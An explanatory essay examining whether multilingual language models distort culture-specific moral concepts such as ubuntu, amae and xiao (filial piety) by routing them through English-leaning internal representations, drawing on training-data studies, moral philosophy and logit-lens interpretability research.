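# Do multilingual language models lose culture-specific moral concepts by processing them through English-like representations?

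## How a multilingual model represents meaning, and what it would mean to lose a moral concept

A multilingual language model reads and writes several languages using one set of learned numbers, called weights. Most of the widely used models learned mostly from English text. Since 2024, researchers have found signs that these models process Chinese, French or Russian through internal states that are closer to English than to the language the user typed. Researchers don't yet know whether this process preserves moral concepts that have no good English word.

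A user might ask a model, in Chinese, whether a daughter who moves abroad for work has failed in xiao (孝), the virtue that English speakers usually call filial piety. The model replies in fluent Chinese, but it may have processed xiao as something like "obedience" or "respect for parents", so that its advice answers a slightly different question. The difference matters in a passage on Confucian duties in *Why China Succeeds* (2026), which treats filial piety as the root of benevolence and quotes the philosopher Xunzi's advice to "follow righteousness rather than one's father". If xiao is read as obedience, Xunzi seems to be telling sons to abandon the virtue.

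### From text to the next token

A language model reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, fragments of words or single Chinese characters, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which covers some languages better than others. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) picked words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. When they translated these words, 55% of the French translations were also single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

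For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest, and each layer adds a correction to it. The vector that stands for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Write $h_j(i)$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, and

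$$h_j(i) = h_{j-1}(i) + f_j\big(h_{j-1}(1), \dots, h_{j-1}(i)\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the function that layer $j$ has learned. Its inputs are the states of the token itself and of everything before it. The state for 孝 can therefore pick up information about the daughter only if she comes earlier in the sentence, and the state of the last token can draw on the entire question.

After the final layer $m$, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score $z_t$ for every token $t$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

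$$z = U\,h_m(\text{last}), \qquad P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

Whatever the model has learned of xiao lies in how its weights transform vectors from one context to another. It has no dictionary entry for the word, and nothing in this procedure labels a hidden state as Chinese or English. Calling a state "closer to English" is a claim about distance or scores under some measuring method, such as the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to a state from an earlier layer. The relevant states are in the middle layers, between those that take in the text and those that prepare the next token. Under the English pivot hypothesis, the model converts Chinese into English-like representations in these layers, works on them and converts them back. Under the shared concept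 space hypothesis, the middle layers represent meanings common to all languages, perhaps with a bias towards English. Wendler and colleagues lean towards a shared space with such a bias, in which the model works with "concepts that are biased toward English".

### How much of the training text is English

Meta reported that English made up 89.70% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. The training text totalled two trillion tokens, so the model still saw 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, enough to learn a good deal of the language, but it saw almost 700 times as much English. *MEXA* (2024), a paper on how English-centred models handle other languages, points out that part of the remaining text has no identified language and that some of that part is program code.

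Llama 2 is an old model, but it remains the standard example partly because developers of later models publish less about their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked whether the documentation for 41 open-weight releases gave the share of each language that made up more than 1% of the training text and explained how the developers had identified the languages. Two releases, including Llama 2, reported both, while its successor, Llama 3.1, did not.

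Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the missing figures from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from only a start marker, ran a language identifier over the results, and assumed that the training text had a similar mix of languages. The table gives some of their percentages. For comparison, it also includes Meta's own figures for Llama 2 and figures for a sample of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

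| | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 (reported) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (estimated) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 (estimated) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 (estimated) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 |

The figures reported for Llama 2 allow a check on the estimates. The method put the languages in much the same order as Meta's table, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. Rank correlation tests order and gives little evidence about the size of each language's share, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The Llama 3.1 estimate is consistent with the 8% of multilingual text in Meta's description of that model's training mixture.

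Other models use different mixtures of languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data non-English. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that a multilingual corpus covering about 30 languages made up 4% of the training data for an open model with a trillion parameters. The non-English data can also be unevenly divided. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, seems to have had plenty of Chinese text from which to learn xiao, but the Bantu languages of southern Africa, in which people speak of ubuntu, share an estimated 1.0% of its data with every other language outside Takase and Honda's list of ten.

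### Why a model borrows from English

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error in predicting the next token. Suppose a model has learned from English text that sick parents need care and that their children often provide it. If Chinese sentences about sick parents produce similar hidden states, the same weights improve predictions in Chinese too. Otherwise, the model has to learn the pattern again from far less text. Sharing representations reduces the data and capacity the model needs, so training can favour it even if no developer planned it.

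Experiments support this, within limits. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 models on over 250 languages. For languages with little data, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved performance as much as enlarging the language's own corpus by up to 33%. Performance in languages with ample data consistently got worse when other languages were added.

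In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on one language helps a model learn another. They compared a model trained only on the target language with a bilingual one, trained on half target and half partner text, and counted the tokens each needed to reach the same prediction error. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed exactly twice as many tokens, so the partner's text contributed nothing. A positive score means that it helped. English ranked among the five best partners for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language, and it helped the others more than they helped it. Pairs that share a script did much better, averaging −0.23 against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, though both averages are negative, so the partner's text typically hindered learning. Chinese and English use different scripts, so a model is unlikely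 to transfer everything it learns from English to Chinese.

Too much English in the training text can also make a model worse in other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, for a model of 1.1 billion parameters trained on a fixed amount of text, error in other languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the mix and then rose. Every model in the table above was trained on well over 40% English, though all of them are larger and learned from far more text.

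All these experiments measure prediction error averaged over large amounts of ordinary text, so a change in how a model handles a single moral term would barely affect the result. They make borrowing plausible but don't show what a model borrows. For xiao, a model can draw on whatever people have written in English about parents and duty, including a good deal of scholarship on Confucius, so a mostly English corpus can still contain the concept.

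### Words, concepts and beliefs

Talk of a "lost concept" can refer to a word, a concept, or a community's beliefs. The word here is the character 孝, or its romanised form, xiao, in an English book. Someone has the concept if they can tell which conduct counts as xiao and why it matters. Two sisters in Chengdu may hold different beliefs about whether moving their father into a care home would be unfilial, but they can only disagree because they share the concept. A model that sides with one sister has not lost the concept, but a model that treats the dispute as being about whether the father gave permission probably has.

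Words in two languages can translate each other and still express different concepts. *Graphilosophy* (2026), a project that maps the Confucian Four Books for Vietnamese learners, translates *ren* with a Vietnamese word for benevolence that carries Buddhist connotations absent from the original usage. The project stores several linked meanings so that the translation does not replace the original concept. A language model does not keep these meanings separate unless it happens to learn to do so in training.

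A lexical gap occurs when one language has no single word for something that another language has a word for. It is weak evidence that speakers lack the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives an example from English. Someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual display may still want to classify an act as lewd in a purely neutral sense. English may have no separate word for that sense, but speakers can convey it with scare quotes or a tone of voice. The entry also allows for a stronger case, in which a society has a different concept of courage from its neighbour's, or none at all. The lack of an English word for xiao therefore does little to show whether a model can represent the concept, which depends on whether the model can put the content together by other means.

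That content is hard to put together because xiao is a thick concept. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate with little description. Calling an act selfish, for example, criticizes it and also reports that the agent gave herself a certain priority over others. Williams called the application of thick concepts both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding", because whether the concept applies depends on the facts, and when it does apply, people often have a reason to act.

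A classical Chinese biography reproduced in *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024), a study of moral values in historical texts, uses the word xiao both to describe conduct and to praise it. A boy who lost his father at ten devotes himself to serving his mother, and the local authorities commend him for it. The English phrases usually used to translate xiao can therefore misrepresent either the conduct or the praise. "Respect for parents" may cover a son who feels warmly towards his parents but does nothing for them. "Obedience" covers many of the right acts but gives an English reader a much weaker reason to admire them.

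A model might be able to repair this by adding the missing approval to a neutral description if the evaluation can be separated from the description, but philosophers dispute whether it can. If it cannot, "looks after his parents, and that is good" will fit the familiar cases but fail in new ones, because extending xiao to them requires a sense of what it is for. A model would not need to endorse filial piety to have that sense, just as atheists can understand "blasphemous".

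### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about the daughter and her Chinese-speaking adviser breaks down into three claims:

1. The hidden states that the model computes for Chinese text in its middle layers lie closer to English than to Chinese.
2. That closeness shapes what the model writes.
3. What the model writes lacks the distinctive content of the concept.

A model's middle layers can lean towards English without visibly damaging the output. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending in *fleur* with the Chinese left blank. The English word "flower" scored highest in the middle layers, and the last layer produced 花, the correct Chinese word. "Flower" and 花 refer to the same things, so the reader loses nothing when the model passes close to one on the way to the other. The researchers left the effect on behaviour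 to future work, and they chose words with a one-token English translation, which excludes the culture-specific concepts that might be lost.

English-like states might also change an answer's emphasis without losing the concept. A reply to the daughter could open with her right to a career, as an American advice column might, and still explain her obligations under xiao accurately. Models do sometimes get such content right, whatever their hidden states resemble. *Flames* (2023), a benchmark of model values in Chinese, includes an answer about zhongyong, an ideal of moderation in dealing with people, and credits it with not equating zhongyong with compromise. The benchmark's explanation adds that the concept is often misunderstood in Chinese society too.

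A thin answer also doesn't prove that English-like states caused it, since the model may have been trained on too little relevant text. Takase and Honda compared Llama 3.1 with a version that other developers had trained further on Japanese. The score rose from 30.7 to 58.3 on one set of questions about Japan and from 27.5 to 65.5 on another, but only from 53.2 to 60.0 on school mathematics in Japanese. A Japanese-heavy model with 3 billion parameters beat a general one with 32 billion on both sets of questions about Japan and lost to it in mathematics. Across the models they tested, cultural scores were loosely correlated with the amount of training on Japanese. The questions tested knowledge of Japan, not moral understanding. The extra Japanese text may also have moved the middle layers away from English. Takase and Honda did not look inside the models, so their results are equally consistent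 with too little training text and with an English pivot.

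## What ubuntu, amae and filial piety contain that their English translations omit

To show that a model has lost a concept, we need a record of what the concept contained. That record should be a list of inferences rather than a dictionary gloss, because the gloss is usually the near-equivalent whose accuracy is in question. The list should contain the conclusions that competent speakers draw on learning that a word applies, but that a reader who knew only the English translation would have no reason to draw. It must also record which inferences are disputed, because speakers of the same language disagree, sometimes sharply, about ubuntu, amae and xiao (filial piety).

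### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. English writers usually translate it as "humanity" or "humanness". In the most basic English sense, every human being has humanity without having to earn it. But Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, wrote that saying someone has ubuntu is high praise. It means the person is generous, hospitable and compassionate, and shares what they have. The English word "humane" conveys part of this meaning.

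Related ideas appear far from South Africa. Zambia's former president Kenneth Kaunda praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* reports that he meant personhood "is not an automatic quality of the human individual" but something people achieve to different degrees.

The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave this idea its best-known statement in a 1984 essay. He held that people become persons by carrying out the obligations that come with their place in a community, and that they can fail to do so. In *Person and community in African thought*, Gyekye (2002) argued that Menkiti had overstated the community's role, and disputed some of his evidence. Menkiti had noted that English speakers call a newborn "it", as if the child were not yet a person. Gyekye replied that Akan, a Ghanaian language, uses one pronoun for babies,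 old men and dogs, so by the same reasoning an old man would not be a person either. Menkiti had also cited the lack of ritual grief when a child dies. Gyekye answered that Akan families hold back for other reasons, such as a belief that too much mourning will make the mother infertile. He concluded that people gain or lose social status over a lifetime, rather than personhood.

Gyekye accepted that Akan speakers say "he is not a person" of someone cruel or selfish, but he took the remark as a judgment of the man's conduct. In his view, everyone is a person with dignity and rights, and because everyone has a capacity for virtue, others may expect virtue of them. He called his position moderate communitarianism, meaning that the community partly makes people who they are, but they can still question its values and reject some of them. On a more sympathetic reading, Menkiti was also making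 a moral claim about good character. If so, the two men disagreed less than Gyekye supposed. On either account, the remark tells an Akan listener about the man's behaviour, while the literal English translation sounds like a false claim that he is not human.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in Johannesburg, tried to turn ubuntu into a theory of right action. He published it in 2007 and revised it for a collection edited by Ukpokolo (2017), *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*. Metz begins with twelve moral judgments that the theory should explain. Six are about equally common among Africans and Westerners, such as the wrongness of deceiving people. He thinks the other six are more common in sub-Saharan Africa. They hold that it is wrong, other things being equal, to

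- make policy over dissent when one could seek consensus;
- make retribution a central aim of criminal justice;
- create wealth mainly by competing;
- distribute wealth mainly according to individual rights, with need coming second;
- ignore communal norms and rituals;
- fail to marry and have children.

Metz describes these as tendencies and draws them from the literature on African ethics, not from a survey. He illustrates the fourth with a saying about a family with two cows. If the first cow gives enough milk for the household, ubuntu requires the family to give the second cow's milk to people in need. Many Westerners would admire the gift without thinking the family owed it.

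Metz then tests six principles against the twelve judgments. Many writers on African ethics hold that right action develops one's own personhood through good relations with others, which is how they read the Nguni proverb "a person is a person through other persons". He objects that this seems to permit someone who will die without a new kidney to kill for one, since only the living can continue relating to others. Adding a rule against violating rights would block that conclusion, but the reason for helping people under this theory would still be the wrong one, namely that it improves the helper.

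Metz's own candidate places moral value in the relationship. He defines harmony as shared identity combined with good will. Shared identity can't be enough, because the members of the party that enforced apartheid strongly shared an identity. Good will alone isn't enough either. Metz imagines two people in separate rooms who press buttons that send each other good things, neither knowing who their own benefactor is. They care for each other but have no life in common. In his theory, an act is right to the extent that it promotes shared identity grounded in good will, and wrong to the extent that it fails to do so and tends to encourage division and ill will. He accepts that the principle needs limits on the means people may use to promote harmony. He also presents it as the best way to unify the judgments, whether or not most Africans would recognise it.

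In his doctoral thesis, Gade (2013) traced ubuntu through written sources back to 1846 and interviewed South Africans between 2008 and 2010 about what it means. Those of African descent gave two kinds of answer. Some described a moral quality. Cecil Mlanjeni, a victim of abuses under apartheid, gave the example of helping a lost stranger by showing him the road, taking him where he wants to go, or, if you have no transport, asking someone who does. Others described a philosophy or worldview in which people are interconnected. Bongani Finca, a former truth commissioner, said that a person who hurts others also hurts himself, and that "we can only be fully human when we are human together". Some speakers gave both kinds of answer.

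The second group of answers seems fairly new. In texts from before the 1960s, Gade found ubuntu used only for a moral quality. The earliest text he found that connects ubuntu with the proverb dates from 1992, during the transition from apartheid, when interconnectedness was a useful argument against segregation. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 then called for "ubuntu but not for victimization" without defining the word. Gade's Google Books search found 194 occurrences for 1993 and 12,600 for 2009. He acknowledges that someone may find an earlier link, but if his dates are roughly right, reducing ubuntu to the proverb presents one recent interpretation as the whole concept.

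In the interviews and texts, speakers also disagree about who counts as a person. Some include all human beings, while others include only black people, only those whom a community has incorporated, or only those who behave acceptably. A model that presents ubuntu as universal kindness reflects only the first view, which is probably the one most English readers would prefer.

Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013), in *The end of ubuntu*, doubt that anyone should promote ubuntu. They call its revival an elite project. They also argue that ubuntu flourished in small, close-knit communities and that the conditions it needs no longer exist. Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, replied that misuse by politicians doesn't refute an ethical theory, and that hospitality to strangers, also central to ubuntu, does not require a small village. Matolino (2015) answered Metz in *A response to Metz's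 reply on the end of ubuntu*, and Adeate (2022) extended the sceptical case in *The end of ubuntu*. Matolino and Kwindingwi mention that people conceive of ubuntu in many ways, but Gade provides stronger evidence that the word does not stand for one fixed concept. Even if the critics are right that ubuntu is obsolete, a translation can still misrepresent what it meant.

### Amae

Amae (甘え) comes from the Japanese verb *amaeru*, which means to presume on another person's affection. A child does this when she can tie her own shoes but holds out her foot for her father to do it. The psychiatrist Takeo Doi made the word famous abroad with *The Anatomy of Dependence*, published in English in 1973. Doi recalled a mother, fluent in both languages, who was telling him in English about her daughter's childhood. She switched to Japanese for one sentence, to say that the girl had not done much *amaeru*.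 When he asked why, she said there was no way to say it in English.

The word "dependence" in the English title leaves out most of what happens between the child and her father. Dependence need not involve affection, as when a patient depends on a dialysis machine. The child doesn't need help with her untied shoe, and her request makes sense only because she trusts that her father will enjoy indulging her, or at least put up with it. Doi traced amae to an infant's wish to be close to its mother, and connected it with Japanese words for what people do and feel when others disappoint that wish, such as *suneru*, to sulk. A refusal can therefore hurt even when the favour was trivial.

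Doi described amae as a feeling and a kind of relationship, but it is also a moral concept because it affects what people may ask of each other and what they may refuse. Japanese speakers use the word to criticise as well as to describe. Said to an adult, *amaeru na* means "stop expecting special treatment". Whether a request is endearing or selfish depends on who is asking whom, and the translation "dependence" barely distinguishes the two.

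Doi used amae to explain much of Japanese society, but later writers have been less convinced. The Korean critic O-Young Lee pointed out that Korean has everyday words for similar behaviour, which weakens the claim that amae is uniquely Japanese. The psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi defined amae as presuming that another person will accept one's inappropriate behaviour or request. His definition excludes ordinary dependence, such as asking for help that one needs and can reasonably expect. Kazuko Behrens argued in 2004 that Japanese speakers use the word more broadly, for anything from a child's wish for affection to an adult's calculated bid for a favour.

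In a 2006 study, *Amae in Japan and the United States*, Niiya, Ellsworth and Yamaguchi tested whether people can have the feeling without the word. They asked Japanese and American participants to imagine a friend making an inappropriate request of them. In both countries, participants tended to associate the request with closeness and to react positively to being the one asked. The Americans evidently understood what the friend was doing without a Japanese word for it. It is harder to tell whether they would group the same cases together or criticise the same excesses, which matters more for judging whether they share the concept.

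### Xiao

The *Analects*, the collection of sayings and conversations attributed to Confucius, does not define xiao. Confucius gives different answers to different people who ask about it. In passage 2.5 he tells a nobleman not to "go against", which sounds like a demand for obedience, but he then explains to a student, Fan Chi, that he meant not going against ritual. A son should follow ritual in serving his parents while they live, in burying them and in sacrificing to them. The last two duties apply after the parents have died and can no longer give orders.

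In passage 2.7, Confucius complains that people now call a son filial if he provides for his parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he says, and without reverence (*jing*, 敬) it is hard to see the difference. The daughter who moved abroad could send home half her salary and still fall short by this standard. Passage 4.19, which is even closer to her case, advises children not to travel far while their parents are alive, and to have a definite destination if they do. A filial adviser might therefore ask whether her parents know where she is and can count on her, as well as whether they gave permission.

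Confucius also expects children to object when their parents are wrong. In *Analects* 4.18, he tells them to do so gently, and to remain reverent and uncomplaining if the parents won't listen. The later *Classic of Filial Piety* goes further. When the disciple Zengzi asks whether following a father's orders is enough to count as xiao, Confucius is appalled and replies that a father with a son who will argue with him will not fall into wrongdoing. The two passages differ on what should happen after the parents refuse to listen.

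Passage 13.18 of the Analects is the hardest to explain if filial piety means obedience. The governor of She boasts of a man in his district so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that there is uprightness in this. The son doesn't need an order from his father to keep quiet, and fathers have the same duty to their sons, though they did not owe them obedience.

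Chinese thinkers have argued about this passage for more than two thousand years. The legalist philosopher Han Fei, writing in the third century BCE, used a version of the sheep story to argue that a father's filial son makes a disloyal subject. In the early 2000s, Liu Qingping argued that the Confucian preference for family encourages corruption, and Guo Qiyong defended the tradition. Contemporary Chinese speakers also differ about xiao more generally. The psychologists Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford (2003), working in Taiwan, distinguished a reciprocal form, which rests on affection and gratitude, from an authoritarian one, in which children suppress their own wishes and comply. "Obedience" fairly conveys part of the authoritarian form, but it is an incomplete translation of xiao.

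English-speaking philosophers have also written about duties to parents, but they base them on different grounds. Jane English argued in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979) that parents' sacrifices do not create debts. She thought adult children should help their parents because of the friendship between them, and that the duties end if the friendship does. Other accounts base the duties on gratitude. Simon Keller found all of these accounts inadequate in *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006). He proposed that parents and children can give each other special goods they could hardly get from anyone else, such as a certain kind of closeness and continuity, and that children have a duty to provide these goods to their parents.

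Keller's theory comes closest to Confucius, because a bank transfer can provide neither the special goods Keller describes nor the reverence Confucius requires. Gratitude could also explain some duties to dead parents. But none of these accounts makes ritual central or treats covering up a parent's theft as upright, and under Jane English's account, a daughter can owe her parents nothing once they have drifted apart. A model that used English-language philosophy to fill in the meaning of xiao would give the daughter abroad intelligent advice that conflicted with the *Analects*.

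### The inferences to look for

The table lists eleven inferences that a speaker can draw from the three concepts. The right-hand column shows what a reader would conclude from the usual English translation alone.

| | From the concept | From the near-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ubuntu** ("humanity") | | |
| 1 | A cruel person has less of it than a kind one. | All human beings have it equally. |
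| 2 | People who brutalise others damage their own humanity and need healing too. | The victim is the one who needs healing. |
| 3 | After a crime, restoring relationships matters more than securing punishment. | The offender deserves humane treatment, whatever happens to the relationship. |
| 4 | A family with milk to spare owes it to neighbours in need. | Sharing the milk would be kind. |
| **Amae** ("dependence") | | |
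| 5 | The person asking may be able to manage alone. | The person asking needs the help. |
| 6 | The request relies on affection, and would be out of place with a stranger. | People can depend on strangers, or on machines. |
| 7 | Granting the request can confirm closeness, and refusing it can hurt even if the favour was trivial. | Refusing leaves a need unmet. |
| **Xiao** ("obedience") | | |
| 8 | A son who supports his parents but treats them with contempt has failed. | A son who does as he is told has succeeded. |
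| 9 | A child who sees a parent about to do wrong should object. | The child should go along with it. |
| 10 | Duties continue after the parents die. | Duties end when there is nobody left to obey. |
| 11 | A child has a reason to conceal a parent's theft, and a parent to conceal a child's. | The child should do whatever the parent says about it. |

Some rows are more open to dispute than others. Rows 2 and 3 come from speakers who understand ubuntu as interconnectedness, and someone who uses the word only for a personal quality might not accept them. Row 5 depends on taking Yamaguchi's narrower definition over Doi's broader one. Han Fei would have agreed that row 11 follows from xiao, and he objected to xiao for that reason. To pass the test, a model has to identify these as conclusions that speakers draw and identify where speakers disagree.

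The comparison is also a little unfair to English because it sets a short English translation against a paragraph explaining the original word. "Filial piety" conveys more than "obedience" to someone who has read Confucius, and English speakers can call a cruel person "inhuman", which treats humanity as something that person lacks.

### Whether English can carry the content

Less famous words also differ in meaning between languages. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 common meanings in 41 languages using word vectors, which a program learns from the contexts in which each word appears. For each meaning, they found the closest words in one language, translated them into a second language, and checked whether they were similarly close to the meaning there. Two languages' words for "father"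 are well aligned if they have much the same closest words at similar distances.

Terms for number, quantity and kinship aligned best. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well, which is surprising if one expects languages to divide the visible world in the same way. Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers lived closer together, had more similar cultures or spoke historically related languages. Geography and culture thus seem to influence even everyday vocabulary.

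The study covers common words, so it has no score for ubuntu or amae. It also measures the contexts in which words appear, which might differ between two communities even when they mean the same thing by a word. The good result for kinship terms doesn't show that xiao translates well either, because Chinese and English speakers can agree on who someone's father is while disagreeing about what that person owes him.

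When no single word matches a concept, a longer description might do better. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent decades developing a method for writing such descriptions. She and her colleagues define complex words using only about 65 simple meanings, including "someone", "want", "good", "bad" and "because", which they believe every language can express. Her definition of amae, in *Understanding Cultures Through Their Key Words* (1997), is roughly: this person feels something good towards me and wants to do good things for me; nothing bad can happen to me when I am near this person; I don't have to do anything because of this. This fits the trust Doi described better than it fits the inappropriate request Yamaguchi considered central. The description may be flawed, or the two men may have been defining slightly different things.

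In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), Wierzbicka applied the same scrutiny to English and argued that "fair" is itself culture-specific, tied to a picture of people who cooperate freely under rules they all accept. German speakers borrowed the word, which suggests that German had no exact equivalent. If she is right, explaining Confucius's reply about the stolen sheep by asking what would be "fair" to the sheep's owner uses one culture-specific concept to explain another. Other linguists question whether her simple meanings are truly universal, and whether anyone could recognise a complex concept from a string of them. The point about "fair" holds even if they are right, because it requires only that English moral words have a history too.

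Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense, which sets a limit on how much translation can lose. To show that another community had such a set, we would need evidence that they were speaking a language and that they held some of their sentences to be true. But evidence of that kind is also evidence about what the sentences mean, so it gives us a start on translating them.

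He also doubted that anyone could clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs when translation partly fails. To begin at all, an interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right about the things around them. If an Akan speaker says of a living neighbour that "he is not a person", it is more sensible to suppose that the word for "person" also has an evaluative use, as Gyekye says, than that the speaker holds an absurd belief about biology. Whether to attribute a strange belief or a different concept depends on which makes better sense of everything else the speaker says. This makes it harder to distinguish losing a concept from merely disagreeing, at least in borderline cases.

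Davidson's argument rules out moral concepts that English speakers could never come to understand. It does not show that English has a one-word translation for every concept, or that a particular translator has explained the concept fully. Metz writes in his chapter for Ukpokolo's collection that ubuntu is difficult to translate because it has so many connotations, but he explains it in English over some twenty pages. The mother of Doi's patient could presumably have explained amae in English in a few minutes, but she switched to Japanese because it had a single word for what she meant.

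The most defensible position is therefore that an English paraphrase can convey much of what a single word omits, though it is longer and may fail in new cases if thick concepts can't be broken into parts. The table above describes these concepts in English, and if their content can be stated in English at all, English-like processing does not by itself make a model lose it. The danger is that the model represents a concept like filial piety as something close to "obedience" when the context requires the fuller meaning that a paraphrase would give.

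## What decoding the middle layers shows, and how far the method can be trusted

If a model treats xiao as something like obedience, the mistake should already be present in its hidden states before it writes the first word of an answer. Anyone who runs an open model can extract those states, but each one is an unlabelled list of thousands of numbers, so researchers need a method for turning it into something readable. Whether a model seems to "think in English" depends partly on the method they choose.

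### The logit lens

The most common method, the logit lens, dates from a 2020 blog post by a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist. It works because a hidden state has the same length at every layer. The model applies its scoring matrix $U$ only to the state that leaves the final layer, but a researcher can apply it to an earlier one:

$$z^{(j)} = U\,h_j(\text{last})$$

The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after $j$ added nothing to the state. Researchers usually rescale the state before computing the scores, as the model does before its own final step.

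Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations (*vertu* 德, *siège* 座, *neige* 雪 and *montagne* 山) and ends with *fleur*. At every layer, they recorded the probability of the correct answer, 花, and of its English equivalent, "flower". They used the same words in two other tasks, where the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill in the missing word in a description, such as a description of something that grows in gardens and that people give as a gift.

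In the largest Llama-2, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language of the leading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads probability across tokens. A uniform guess among 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, so the readings from the first half of the model are close to noise. An entropy of one or two bits is like a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

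The two smaller Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, from a different developer, behaved in much the same way, except in the Chinese repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rose with or before that of the English one. In Estonian, which is rare in Llama-2's training text, the smallest model never filled the gap correctly. Yet the correct Estonian word had a probability slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens was decoding to English, and this fell to zero by the last layer.

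The other column in the table concerns what the lens cannot detect. It responds only to the part of a state that lines up with the rows of $U$. Anything at right angles to every row adds nothing to any token's score, though later layers can still use it. Wendler and colleagues estimated the visible part with a quantity they called token energy. If $u_t$ is the row for token $t$, the energy $E$ of a state $h$ is given by

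$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An energy of 100% means that the state lines up with the vocabulary about as well as a typical token does. At 20%, most of the state points elsewhere. "Flower" wins in the middle layers because it scores best on the small part that the lens can detect.

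This is why they described English as a semantic pivot and not a purely lexical one. On their account, the model builds a representation of the concept instead of translating *fleur* into "flower" and working from that. English words lie closer to this representation than Chinese words do because the model saw much more English in training. The energy figures fit this account but do not prove it. Even in the last layers, when the model is about to output 花, the energy reaches only 30%, so a state with low energy could still stand for a particular word.

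### A state that decodes as English without any translation

A small example with invented numbers shows how a hidden state can decode as English even though the model hasn't translated it into English. Suppose a model has only four tokens and three coordinates. The first coordinate is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The second is positive for flowers and negative for snow. The third holds information about the context, such as the requirement to answer in Chinese, and has no effect on which token the state decodes to.

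| Token | Language | Meaning | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 花 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 雪 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The English words have larger numbers in the meaning column. This reflects Wendler and colleagues' suggestion that heavy exposure to English ties English words more closely to concepts.

In this example, the state halfway through the model is $(0, 2, 6)$. The coordinates represent language, the concept of flowers, and the instruction to answer in Chinese, which is strong here. A token's score is the sum of the products of its coordinates and the state's matching coordinates. "Flower" gets $0 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 6 \times 0 = 4$, and 花 gets 2. The other two tokens get negative scores. The logit lens turns these scores into a probability of 88% for "flower" and 12% for 花. The most probable word is English, even though the state's language coordinate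 is zero.

The last layers then use the instruction, adding $(-3, 0, -6)$ to give $(-3, 2, 0)$. 花 now has a probability of 96%, and token energy rises from 35% to 90%. The real model showed a smaller rise at the same point, when the Chinese word became the most probable.

Suppose the model really had translated *fleur* into English and stored a signal to translate it back. The state might be $(1, 2, 6)$, which includes the entire vector for "flower". The lens would then give "flower" a probability of 98%, so a researcher who saw only the decoded words could hardly tell whether the model had translated the word.

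The same ambiguity affects xiao. If "obedience" takes the place of "flower", and the third coordinate holds what "obedience" leaves out, such as reverence and the duty to object when a father does wrong, the lens would print "obedience". It would also print "obedience" if the third coordinate were empty and the model had lost the rest of the concept. In the state $(0, 2, 6)$, the third coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared length, and the lens cannot detect any of it.

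### English in ordinary sentences

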